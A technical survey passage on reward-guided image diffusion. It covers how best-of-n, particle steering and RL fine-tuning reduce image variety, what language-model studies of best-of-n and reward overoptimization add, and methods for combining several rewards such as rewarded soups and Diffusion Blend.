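Best-of-n and light guidance keep most of the base model's variety, while particle resampling and reinforcement learning tend to produce nearly identical images. Every method loses more variety as it optimizes the reward more strongly, though some newer fine-tuning methods recover much of what is lost.

Variety for one prompt is how much its images differ, for example whether four pictures of "Four wolves in the park" show different scenes or repeat the same one. Variety across prompts is whether different prompts still lead to different styles. Models trained with Flow-GRPO can lose variety across prompts too. When McAllister and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, the checkpoints at epochs 670 and 1,000 produced images in the same simple cartoon style for most prompts.

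A reward model scores one image at a time, so it can't detect either loss. Users notice the lack of variety when they ask for several ideas and get only one. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a model trained with Flow-GRPO generating nearly the same person each time for a portrait prompt and nearly the same room for a living-room prompt. Low variety also limits further improvement, because reinforcement learning relies on differences within a group of images, and best-of-n gains little from choosing among 16 near-copies.

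### Measuring variety

The simplest measure for one prompt is the average distance d over all pairs of its images:

D = average of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i < j

A perceptual distance compares features that a neural network extracts from the images, so moving a wolf by a few pixels changes the distance little. DreamSim diversity uses one such distance. The DreamSim network turns each image into a vector of length 1, and the distance between two images is the squared difference between their vectors. McAllister and colleagues generate four images for each of 3,200 prompts and average the distance over the six pairs for each prompt.

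The average distance between images is a poor measure of how many different pictures a set contains. If the distance is 0 between images of the same scene and 1 otherwise, a hundred images split evenly between two scenes have an average distance of 0.51, and a hundred split evenly among ten scenes have 0.91. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set, would be 2 in the first case and 10 in the second.

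Another measure is the entropy of the images' CLIP embeddings, the vectors that CLIP uses to represent them. If the embeddings follow a normal distribution, their entropy is

H = constant + ½·Σ log λₖ,

where λₖ is the variance along the k-th main direction. Doubling the spread in one direction quadruples its variance and raises the entropy by 0.69. The DAS experiment used this measure along with pairwise distance.

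### How search narrows the choice

Separate runs of best-of-n are independent, but each one is biased toward images with a high reward. If one wolf picture in five shows snow, and pictures with snow always score higher than those without, best-of-4 returns a snow scene 59% of the time and best-of-16 returns one 97% of the time.

A user who wants four pictures can choose them from 16 candidates in two ways. Four separate runs of best-of-4 give four snow scenes 12% of the time, compared with 40% for keeping the top four of all 16. The separate runs use the same compute and keep more variety, but their average reward is lower.

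Particle methods have a stronger tendency to narrow because resampling copies particles. After one resampling in FK steering, any two particles come from the same parent with probability

Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is each parent's share of the total weight. For four equally good particles, this is 25%. For the four wolf pictures with weights of 2.7, 7.4, 55 and 148 in the earlier example, it is 55%. After four resamplings as uneven as that one, any two final images would share an ancestor with probability 1 − 0.45⁴, or 96%.

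Fresh noise makes copied particles differ, but those copied late in sampling share a layout and differ only in detail. DAS, a particle method that applies the reward weakly at first, still kept about as much variety as the base model in its developers' tests. Even so, someone who wants four different good images is better off running four separate searches than taking the top four particles from one FK steering run.

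### Several good images from one run

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, propose a way to improve all the particles in a run without copying any. At a few steps, their method, BoNG, scores every particle's clean-image estimate and finds the best one, x̂*. It then pulls each of the other particles toward x̂* by changing its score, the direction toward more probable images:

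s_new(xₜ) = s(xₜ) + (w/σₜ²)·(x̂* − x̂)

Here x̂ is the particle's own clean-image estimate, σₜ is the noise level and w is the guidance strength. The best particle continues unchanged because the difference is zero for that particle. BoNG needs some decoding and scoring, but no reward gradients or extra passes through the denoising network.

The table shows averages over four images per prompt from Stable Diffusion v1.5, with ImageReward as the optimized reward. Variety is the average distance between CLIP embeddings, and time is the total for all four images on an A100. LiDAR is a guidance method that generates quick preview images, then steers toward the good ones.

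| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Variety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary sampling | 0.00 | 0.426 | 0.313 | 7.1 s |
| best four of five | 0.18 | 0.453 | – | 8.8 s |
| Universal Guidance | 0.27 | 0.364 | 0.461 | 57.9 s |
| DATE | 0.38 | 0.450 | 0.327 | 32.7 s |
| LiDAR | 0.39 | 0.473 | 0.280 | 13.6 s |
| BoNG | 0.51 | 0.511 | 0.224 | 8.1 s |
| FK steering | 0.64 | 0.517 | 0.155 | 8.2 s |

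FK steering has the highest reward but loses half the variety, while BoNG loses 28%. DATE loses none and still improves on ordinary sampling, but it takes over four times as long. Universal Guidance produces the most varied images but has the lowest GenEval score, so a high variety score can also come from images that no longer fit the prompt.

Lowering w in BoNG gives more variety but less reward. At w = 2, variety is 0.315, about the same as in ordinary sampling, and the average ImageReward is 0.22. That reward is slightly higher than the average for the best four of five images, and it takes a little less time to reach. Kim and colleagues describe BoNG's main setting as free of collapse, but the variety score they cite, 0.319, comes from w = 1, where ImageReward barely rises. The main comparison uses w = 6, where variety clearly falls.

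### Why reward training narrows the model

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that maximizing the average reward without a penalty makes a model collapse to the top-scoring image. The paper uses this proof to explain why a remedy tried in DRaFT, randomly switching off parts of the reward model during training, failed. Averaging over the random parts produces another fixed reward with its own top-scoring image, so the model still collapses.

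The proof assumes that the reward isn't flat at its maximum. A yes/no check for four wolves is flat there because all correct pictures get the same score, so the reward doesn't favor any one of them. The kind of reward seems to matter in practice. McAllister and colleagues trained on PickScore, on a vision-language model's answer to whether the image matches the prompt, and on a combination of the two. All three reduced variety, PickScore fastest and the yes/no question slowest. This fits the flat-reward explanation, though their experiment didn't test it.

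The choice of algorithm mattered less. FDFO raises the reward much faster than Flow-GRPO, but at the same reward both have lost about the same amount of variety. With either method, a KL penalty preserves more variety but lowers prompt fit and preference scores. The balance depends strongly on the penalty's strength, and FDFO works best with a weaker penalty than Flow-GRPO. Adding classifier-free guidance to the tuned model has the opposite effect, improving prompt fit and preference scores but reducing variety further.

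### An entropy bonus that does nothing

In language models, a common defence against collapse is to reward entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are at each step. Tan and colleagues explain why the same idea fails for flow models. Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution, whose entropy is

H = (d/2)·log(2πe·σₜ²),

where d is the number of values in the noisy image and σₜ² is the variance of the fresh noise. The image size fixes d and the sampler's noise schedule fixes σₜ², so training can't change the entropy. It can only move the mean of each step. If the means all lead toward the same grey wolf on the same lawn, every step is as random as before and the finished pictures still look alike.

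Their replacement, perceptual entropy, measures how much the noise changes what the picture shows:

H_perc = average of ‖φ(xₜ₋₁) − φ(m)‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant

Here m is the point the step would have reached without fresh noise, and φ decodes an image and passes it through a network that represents its content. This measures variation around single steps, so its connection to variety among finished images is partly empirical.

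Tan and colleagues use perceptual entropy in two ways. Perc-EC adds it, multiplied by a weight λ, to each image's reward. Perc-VC gives a bonus when the noise changes the picture's content more than it changes the compressed image that the generator works on. Both methods put entropy into the reward because using it as a separate training objective made training unstable. They add 1–3% to training time.

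The variety test used FLUX.1-dev trained on PickScore and generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. In the Perc-EC and Perc-VC rows below, φ uses PickScore's network. The two variety columns use DINO, a different image network, so they are a held-out check.

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.226 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.38 | 0.54 | 2.8 |
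| with KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.29 | 0.61 | 3.6 |
| with ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 1.36 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
| with Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 | 0.246 | 1.49 | 0.61 | 3.6 |
| with Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.45 | 0.66 | 4.1 |
| with Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.34 | 0.78 | 6.4 |

Flow-GRPO cuts the effective number of different images nearly in half, and the ordinary entropy bonus doesn't help. Perc-VC keeps as much variety as the KL penalty and has a higher PickScore than plain Flow-GRPO, whereas the KL penalty loses more than half of the PickScore gain. With λ = 0.10, Perc-EC produces more varied images than the base model and still scores higher on both rewards.

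Twenty volunteers compared sets of images from Perc-EC and Flow-GRPO, for 100 judgments in total. They found Perc-EC more varied in 82% of judgments and preferred it overall in 64%. The two were close on quality, with Perc-EC chosen in 38% of judgments and Flow-GRPO in 43%. The study covered only 20 pairs of image sets, and the volunteers were graduate students and researchers who knew the field.

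A released model may also have lost variety before anyone steers or tunes it. On the same test, SDXL has a Vendi score of 8.5. Qwen-Image, whose developers used both preference optimization and reinforcement learning, scores 2.8, the same as FLUX.1-dev after Flow-GRPO. These models differ in many other ways, so post-training may not be the whole cause. Whatever the cause, best-of-n on Qwen-Image can only choose from the narrow range of images the model produces.

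### Letting the base model start the picture

Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), from Jena and colleagues, recovers variety after training by using both models during sampling:

s(xₜ) = γ(t)·s_base(xₜ) + (1 − γ(t))·s_tuned(xₜ)

The base model's weight, γ, falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. The base model therefore determines most of the layout, where much of the variety comes from, and the tuned model fills in the details. Steps that mix the two need a pass through each model, so sampling can take up to twice as much computation.

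Jena and colleagues tested AIG on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SDXL, which they had fine-tuned with DRaFT on PickScore or HPSv2. They compared AIG with a KL penalty during training and with LoRA scaling, which multiplies the added weights by a number between 0 and 1 to weaken the tuning equally at every step. To measure variety, they compared the tuned model's images with the base model's. One of their measures compares only how spread out the two sets of images are, so changing the style doesn't in itself lower a model's score.

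With PickScore as the reward, AIG gave the best combinations of reward and variety on both generators, though its lead was smaller with HPSv2. AIG is also easier to adjust than a KL penalty, because a user can change γ for every image, while each new KL strength requires another training run of 32 H100-hours. The right KL strength for one generator may not suit another. SDXL gave good images at a strength of 10, but Stable Diffusion v1.4 broke down at that strength.

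In one study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes comparing nine images from AIG with nine from plain DRaFT, shown side by side. They preferred AIG for variety and quality and rated prompt fit about the same. However, plain DRaFT is a weak baseline for variety because it has no protection against collapse.

AIG works best when every kind of picture the base model draws has a better-looking version nearby. That is plausible for style but less so for counting. If the base model lays out three wolves, the tuned model may take over too late to add a fourth. Consistent with this, Jena and colleagues found little improvement in prompt fit, and in Bhatnagar's experiment with switching models partway, most of the gain in correctness disappeared when the base model ran the early steps. For rewards that depend on layout, AIG would probably lose much of the benefit of training.

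## What do comparisons in language models add?

Researchers have compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning longest in language models. There they can measure directly how far each method shifts the model's output distribution, and they have tried much larger values of n than most image studies use. By analogy, these results suggest what to expect from image generators, but image experiments have to confirm it.

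### An experiment with a known true reward

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of an optimization run, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then used the proxies to guide either best-of-n or reinforcement learning (RL).

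With both methods the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

RL: R = d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it on new results up to n = 60,000. The best-of-n curve falls back to zero at 4 times the KL divergence of its peak, and the RL curve at 7.4 times that of its own peak. Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold rewards.

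Gao and colleagues found that RL needed a far larger KL divergence from the base model than best-of-n for a similar gain. They advise against using KL to compare the two methods, because some changes to a model increase it without affecting the proxy or gold reward. At the same proxy reward, the methods looked much more alike, although RL had the lower gold reward at first and reached a higher peak. A larger KL therefore doesn't by itself mean that RL overoptimizes sooner. For images too, comparing methods at equal proxy reward is probably fairer than at equal KL.

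The gold reward is a language model built like the proxies, so it may make some of the same errors. The main results also cover only one RL algorithm, PPO, and one set of prompts.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the RL curve to DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward, and the curve fit with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Training on a fixed set of preferences therefore does not fully protect against overoptimization, and Diffusion-DPO's good results on SDXL might not last if training went much further.

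### Why best-of-n is hard to beat

The win rate is the probability that a method's output scores higher than a single output from the base model, with ties counting half. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n independent draws from the base model, and the output it is compared with is one more independent draw. If no scores tie, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only lower this probability.

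The best possible win rate for a given KL divergence comes from the reward-tilted distribution whose reward is u, the share of base-model outputs that score lower. Without ties, short formulas give both its win rate and its KL divergence. The last column of the table covers a different rule, which draws outputs until one passes a fixed threshold. If a share w of outputs passes, the rule's KL divergence is log(1/w) and its win rate is 1 − w/2.

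| n | KL divergence | Best-of-n | Best possible | Draw until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 73.5% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 92.0% |

Best-of-n is almost optimal for the KL it uses, but not for the compute. In the last row, 16% of outputs pass the threshold, so sampling until one passes takes 6.3 draws on average instead of 16. Setting the threshold requires knowing what a high reward is for each prompt.

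This near-optimality assumes that ties are rare and that wins are judged by the same reward used to pick the output. Best-of-n therefore raises the measured reward efficiently, whether or not that reward is a good measure of quality.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for the average reward. They treat a response as a long sequence of independent tokens and the reward as a sum over those tokens. As the sequence gets longer, best-of-n with n = exp(Δ) approaches the best policy with a KL divergence of Δ from the base model. This gives little support for images, since the number of wolves in a picture is not a sum over independent patches. In practice, best-of-n also can't move as far from the base model as RL can, since reaching a KL divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 draws.

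### When the reward is wrong

Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about best-of-n with an imperfect reward, mostly because they measure different things. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the average true reward and measures the reward model's error, ε, as a root-mean-square difference from the true reward. Drawing more outputs makes a good one more likely to appear, but it also makes the reward model more likely to misjudge an unusual one. Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall in true reward can shrink only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while an ideal method's shortfall would shrink in proportion to ε. If the error became 1,000 times smaller, best-of-n's shortfall might become only 100 times smaller.

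One proposed method weights each output by how far its reward exceeds a threshold and gives no weight to outputs below it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while this method's accuracy did not fall.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies the win rate instead. Its ε is roughly how often the reward model ranks two ordinary outputs in the wrong order. Measured by win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The bad cases in the earlier theory involve rare outputs with large reward errors, and these outputs hardly affect a win rate. Win rates suit image preference models, which learn from comparisons, but they would be a poor guide where a rare failure does serious harm.

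Best-of-n can still get worse if n is too large. To address this, Sriraman and Block pick at random from the top n/M outputs, such as the top eight when n = 64 and M = 8. With M = 8, no output becomes more than eight times as likely as under the base model, however large n gets. In this example, the method uses four times the compute of best-of-16 and has a slightly lower measured win rate, about 93%, so it mainly helps people who cannot tune n.

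Soft best-of-n, the importance sampling described earlier, also avoids always taking the top score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if rewards lie between 0 and R, its KL divergence from the base model is at most

log( n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−R/β)) ).

For n = 16 and β = R, this limit is 0.90. As β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n and the limit rises to log 16, or 2.77.

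Aminian and colleagues' bound on the loss of true reward is tighter for ordinary best-of-n if the reward is correct. Soft selection with an intermediate β can have the tighter bound if the reward is wrong and its largest errors are sufficiently worse than its typical ones. A tighter upper bound does not prove that soft selection works better in a particular case, but their experimental results were consistent with this. They used a language model with 1 billion parameters, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and another language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the fall.

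For images, picking from the top n/M has a practical advantage over soft selection because it depends only on the order of the scores. A β that suits ImageReward, whose scores run from about −2 to 2, would make selection by PickScore almost random, because PickScore values differ by only a few hundredths.

### Training a model for the search that follows

Ordinary RL improves the average response, but a user who applies best-of-4 cares about the best of four. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, prove that for any such procedure there is a transformed reward that makes ordinary RL with a KL penalty aim at the right target. Their practical method has three steps:

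1. Draw 100 base-model responses to each training prompt and replace a new response's reward with u, the share of those responses that it beats.
2. Transform u to suit the search. For best-of-4 they use exp(10u).
3. Run ordinary RL with a KL penalty on the transformed reward.

The transformation concentrates training on excellent responses. Improving a response from the worst to the median adds 147 to its reward, while improving it from the 90th percentile to the top adds about 13,900. The safety reward, −exp(−10u), instead mainly penalizes the worst responses, because an attacker may keep trying until the model gives a harmful answer.

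InfAlign raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on a helpfulness task and 8% on summarization, compared with the best existing method. Against an attacker who picks the worst response, the gain was up to 5%. A larger model from the same family as the trained one judged the responses, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

The idea also applies to images because it needs only samples and scores, and the QUPO experiment supports it. QUPO, which rewards images for improving the best of k, stayed ahead of the base model in large searches, while Flow-GRPO did not. However, InfAlign's first step could take a lot of compute. For 20,000 training prompts, the number used for Flow-DPPO, it would need 2 million base images, over 11 times as many as FDFO's whole training run. Flow-GRPO already gets a rougher ranking without this step by comparing each image with others for the same prompt.

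### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Another option is to train the model until one response is as good as the best of n. Rewriting the earlier formula for best-of-n's distribution shows what such a model has to learn:

q(x) = n·uⁿ⁻¹·p(x) = n·p(x)·exp( (n − 1)·log u )

When there are no ties, the best-of-n distribution is exactly the reward-tilted distribution for the reward log u with β = 1/(n − 1), so an RL method could in principle learn it. Best-of-n does not match any tilt of the original reward.

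Best-of-n distillation trains a language model to imitate best-of-n sampling. BOND does this repeatedly, applying best-of-n to the newly trained model in each round. If the imitation is perfect, n multiplies across rounds, so five rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-1,024. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that this process converges. Without a pull back toward the base model, it ends with only top-scoring responses, which would be the worst possible result if the reward were flawed. Repeated distillation removes the limit that makes a single best-of-n fairly safe. Mixing in some of the base model at each round restores a balance between win rate and KL.

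Their method, WIND, approximates the same end point with less sampling, using two responses per prompt in each update. They trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds and compared it with a variant of BOND and with SPPO, which trains a model against its own responses:

| Method, after three rounds | GSM8K (maths) | HellaSwag (common sense) | MT-Bench (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOND variant | 76.1 | 77.4 | 7.78 |
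| SPPO | 74.9 | 80.9 | 7.91 |
| WIND | 77.2 | 79.3 | 8.20 |

WIND's sampling was also much faster. However, both baselines are trained models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of best-of-n's gain distillation preserves. WIND's loss uses the numbers from which a language model computes the probability of a response. A diffusion model has no such numbers for a finished image, so an image version would need a substitute, such as the denoising errors in Diffusion-DPO.

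### What carries over to images

The results for best-of-n carry over to image generators most easily, because they require only independent samples and a way to rank them. The image sampler can be deterministic, as long as each image starts from fresh noise. The main exception is a yes/no reward, which produces many ties. If the base model draws four wolves 30% of the time, a method that always succeeds has a win rate of 85%, because it ties with the base model's correct images and each tie counts as half a win.

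The RL curve is harder to apply to diffusion models because its horizontal axis is the KL divergence between finished outputs, and adding up the changes at each denoising step gives only an upper bound on that divergence. Measured reward would work as the axis instead. In the closest image experiment, DAS and SEIKO reached similar aesthetic scores, but SEIKO's images had much lower ImageReward. This resembles the early part of the language result, where RL had the lower gold reward at the same proxy reward. However, DAS is not best-of-n, and SEIKO backpropagates the reward instead of using RL.

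The language experiments also don't cover methods that use the reward's gradient to optimize each output individually. These methods are very important for images, and they are an exception to the pattern that different methods give similar results at the same reward. In the DTO experiments, for example, best-of-20 and DATE reached similar scores on the optimized reward but very different scores on ImageReward.

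Scoring unfinished outputs helps in both fields. According to Beirami and colleagues, language models that choose among candidates block by block generally need about a tenth as many candidates as when they choose among complete outputs, for a similar trade-off between reward and KL. PSP saves less on images, and it sometimes drops the best image early. The basic theory of best-of-n doesn't account for such losses.

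Reward models also make different mistakes on text and images. Text rewards can favour long answers, while image rewards can favour strong colours or miss an extra limb. The fitted constants, and the n at which quality starts to fall, therefore have to come from image experiments. So far best-of-n on images has mostly levelled off, as it did in Bhatnagar's tests with up to 32 images. A decline may appear only at much larger n. *Spectral Evolution Search* searched over 200 images per prompt, but it reported only the reward it was optimizing, so its results could not reveal a decline.

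Theory doesn't rule out an earlier decline either. Sriraman and Block show that the gap between measured and true win rate is at most n·ε. The large reward model that Balashankar and colleagues used as a judge matched human labels on about 77% of pairs. Some of the disagreement is label noise, but if ε were 0.23, the bound would exceed 1 and be uninformative from n = 5 onward. Image reward models are probably no more accurate, given how often ImageReward missed visible flaws in the test by Hong and colleagues.

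As in language models, RL reaches a higher peak in images, where one image from a well-matched Flow-GRPO model beats best-of-16 overall. The finding about KL penalties is less certain. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. With Flow-GRPO on images, a KL penalty kept more variety but gave up some of the reward, and early stopping might have done the same. Comparing a penalized model with an earlier checkpoint of an unpenalized run at the same reward would show whether the penalty adds anything.

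## How can several rewards be combined?

Someone who wants an image to be beautiful and to match its prompt has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Steering can change this balance from image to image without any training. Fine-tuned models can also let the balance vary, if a separate model is tuned for each reward and the sampler mixes their predictions. In tests on Stable Diffusion, mixing predictions worked much better than averaging the models' weights.

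### What a compromise looks like

Suppose a generator produces four candidate images for the prompt "Four wolves in the park", and each image gets one score out of 10 for beauty and another for fidelity to the prompt.

| Image | Beauty | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| a superb photograph of an empty park | 9 | 1 |
| four clumsy wolves | 1 | 9 |
| three decent wolves | 4 | 4 |
| three blurry wolves | 3 | 3 |

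The image of blurry wolves scores lower than the image of decent wolves on both rewards, so there is no reason to choose it. None of the other three images beats another on both rewards. They form the Pareto front, the set of options where switching to another option cannot raise one reward without lowering another. The same idea applies to whole models and their average rewards. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) define the front relative to a particular training procedure, because nobody knows the best trade-off that any procedure could reach.

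The usual way to choose among such options is a weighted sum,

r_w(x) = w₁·r₁(x) + … + w_k·r_k(x),

where the weights add up to 1 and none is negative. With equal weights, the empty park and the clumsy wolves both get 5 and the decent wolves get 4. No other weights would select the decent wolves either, because one of the other two images always gets at least 5. Someone who wants a picture that is tolerable in both respects would do better to set a minimum for each reward. Best-of-n can follow such a rule, since it only needs some way to choose.

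### Rewards on different scales

Weights don't reflect each reward's influence if the rewards vary by very different amounts. In Kim and colleagues' multi-reward experiment with DAS, the average aesthetic scores span about 3 points and the average CLIPScores only about 0.2, so an equally weighted sum would depend almost entirely on the aesthetic score. Kim and colleagues multiply CLIPScore by 20, which widens its range to about 4.

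*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) rescales VILA, an aesthetic score between 0 and 1, to 4r − 2, so that it runs from −2 to 2 like ImageReward. It also subtracts 19 from PickScore. Only the multiplication by 4 affects the reward-tilted distribution, because subtracting a constant changes every image's unnormalized probability by the same factor, which the normalizing constant Z cancels.

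Reinforcement learning can rescale the rewards automatically. Ping and colleagues use GDPO, which standardizes each reward separately within a group of images before combining them. Suppose four images have counting rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, and PickScores between 0.21 and 0.23. PickScore would barely affect a plain sum, while standardization gives both rewards equal influence. But a meaningless difference in PickScore can then count as much as a missing object.

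Gradient guidance can combine rewards by dividing each reward's gradient by its length before applying the weights, as Cheng and colleagues do for one of their baselines. Each reward's weight then sets the strength of its influence at every step, even if the image already satisfies that reward. The combined guidance no longer corresponds to any fixed weighted sum of the rewards.

### Weighted sums in steering and training

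Steering can use several rewards by replacing r with the combined reward r_w. This needs no training and no more evaluations of the generator than steering with one reward, but k reward models have to score each candidate.

Kim and colleagues steered with

w·(aesthetic score) + (1 − w)·20·CLIPScore

for w = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. They compared DAS with DDPO and AlignProp in two forms: averages of LoRA weights tuned separately on each reward, and direct training on the sum with w = 0.5. DAS had the best trade-offs, and direct training on the sum did not improve on the averaged LoRAs. For the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog", DAS drew the dog whenever the aesthetic weight was below 0.9, while the averaged LoRAs sometimes left it out. Both scores in this comparison are rewards that the methods optimized, so it does not show that people would prefer the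 pictures.

Training on a weighted sum of rewards produces a model with one fixed balance between them, and each new balance needs another training run. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible balances for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four.

Ping and colleagues trained FLUX.2 klein, a flow model with 9 billion parameters, with one such balance, giving every reward equal weight:

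| Model | GenEval 2 | CLIP score | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 25.4 | 0.281 | 20.92 | 0.228 |
| Flow-GRPO | 46.8 | 0.371 | 25.61 | 0.412 |
| Flow-DPPO | 57.7 | 0.364 | 25.76 | 0.418 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 55.2 | 0.386 | 26.15 | 0.427 |

All four scores rose together, so these rewards do not conflict badly. Both versions of Flow-DPPO are on the Pareto front of this table, since one has the higher GenEval 2 score and the other leads on the remaining measures. Flow-DPPO also raised PickScore from 20.05 to 22.90 on prompts from a different dataset, so the gain was not limited to the kind of prompt used in training.

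Training on several rewards can also move a model further from its starting point than training on one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a KL divergence from the base model of 0.00249 after Flow-DPPO training on several rewards, compared with 0.00116 after training on GenEval 2 alone.

### Averaging the weights of tuned models

Rewarded soups avoid a separate run for every balance. Starting from the same base model, one tunes a model for each reward and then averages their weights:

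θ = w₁·θ₁ + … + w_k·θ_k

This takes k training runs, and the averaged model is as fast as the base model. Users can choose the balance after training.

Nothing guarantees that averaged weights make a good model. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses, that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores, and that the averaged models lie on the Pareto front. They prove that both hold approximately in a simplified case, which is realistic only while the tuned weights stay close together. Starting from the same pretrained model helps keep them close.

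The soup worked well for a language model with 7 billion parameters that wrote summaries. Rame and colleagues measured how far each method's front fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news articles, the soup scored 0.367, behind the 0.340 from training separately for each balance of rewards. On Reddit posts, the soup was slightly ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186.

LoRAs add a practical trap. A LoRA stores the change to a weight matrix as a product B·A of two thin matrices, and an equal soup should average the products. If a program averages the Bs and the As separately, the change becomes

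¼·(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁),

so each LoRA has half its intended effect, and two unwanted cross terms appear.

### Mixing predictions instead

Diffusion Blend keeps the tuned models separate and averages their predictions at every step:

ε̂ = w₁·ε₁(xₜ) + … + w_k·ε_k(xₜ)

This differs from a soup because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The prediction made with the average of two sets of weights can be far from the average of the two predictions.

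For finished images, combining the models is simple in theory. If each model samples exactly from the distribution tilted by its own reward, the target for the weighted reward is their weighted geometric mean, apart from the constant Z:

p·exp(r_w/β) = [p·exp(r₁/β)]^w₁ · … · [p·exp(r_k/β)]^w_k

This rule fails for noisy, half-finished images. Exact steering follows the gradient of log h, where h is the average of exp(r/β) over the images that a noisy image could still become. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become a beautiful picture of an empty park (beauty 2, fidelity 0) or a clumsy picture of four wolves (beauty 0, fidelity 2), with β = 1 and equal weights. Both outcomes have a combined reward of 1, so the correct log h is 1. For each reward alone, log h is log((e² + 1)/2), or about 1.43, so averaging the two gives 1.43 instead of 1.

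Mixing therefore credits the noisy image with the beauty of one possible picture and the fidelity of the other. A second noisy image that is certain to score 1.2 on both rewards would be a better choice, but mixing ranks it lower. Hölder's inequality implies that mixing can overvalue a noisy image whose outcome is uncertain, but never undervalue it.

Cheng and colleagues justify mixing with the approximation

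∇ log E[ exp(r/β) | xₜ ] ≈ ∇ E[ r/β | xₜ ].

The right-hand side is linear in r, so under this approximation the pushes for separate rewards add up to the push for their weighted sum. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation error. The bound is small when the reward can already be predicted well from the noisy image, as it can near the end of sampling. It grows when β is very small, and they warn that the method might then fail.

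Running k models at each step takes k times as much computation. A faster variant picks one LoRA at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the weights, so it needs only one model evaluation per step. Cheng and colleagues prove that this gives the same distribution as mixing when the steps are infinitely small, because the random choices average out.

The same approach can adjust the strength of a single reward. Mixing the base and tuned models as (1 − λ)·ε_base + λ·ε_tuned approximates training with β/λ in place of β. Unlike the shares in Annealed Importance Guidance, λ stays constant during sampling. It can also exceed 1, which exaggerates the tuning. The mixed models' rewards closely followed those of models retrained at each strength, and a λ above 1 sometimes corrected colours that the retrained model got wrong.

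| Method | Training runs for k rewards | Model evaluations per step |
|---|---|---|
| steering with a weighted sum | none | one per candidate or particle |
| training on a weighted sum | one for each balance | 1 |
| rewarded soup | k | 1 |
| Diffusion Blend | k | k |
| Diffusion Blend, one LoRA per step | k | 1 |

Classifier-free guidance doubles the evaluations in every row.

These numbers change the break-even point when customers want different balances of the same two rewards. If a training run again takes 100 GPU-hours and the alternative is best-of-4 with SDXL, two runs save compute overall after about 77,000 images with a soup or one LoRA per step, and after about 115,000 with full Diffusion Blend. Ten customers who want 10,000 images each would therefore justify a soup or one LoRA per step, but not quite full Diffusion Blend, provided that the images are as good as those from search.

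### How well mixing works

Cheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DPOK, once on ImageReward and once on VILA, using 25 prompts about coloured objects. They tested it on 1,000 similar prompts. For reference, they did a separate training run for each balance of the two rewards. One baseline, CoDe, repeatedly advances 20 particles by a few steps and keeps the most promising one. Each cell below gives ImageReward first and VILA second. The base model scores −0.22 and −0.14.

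| Method | 20% ImageReward | 50% ImageReward | 80% ImageReward | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate training run | 0.24, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.14 | 0.43, −0.11 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.05, 0.38 | 0.27, 0.21 | 0.36, −0.01 | 11.1 |
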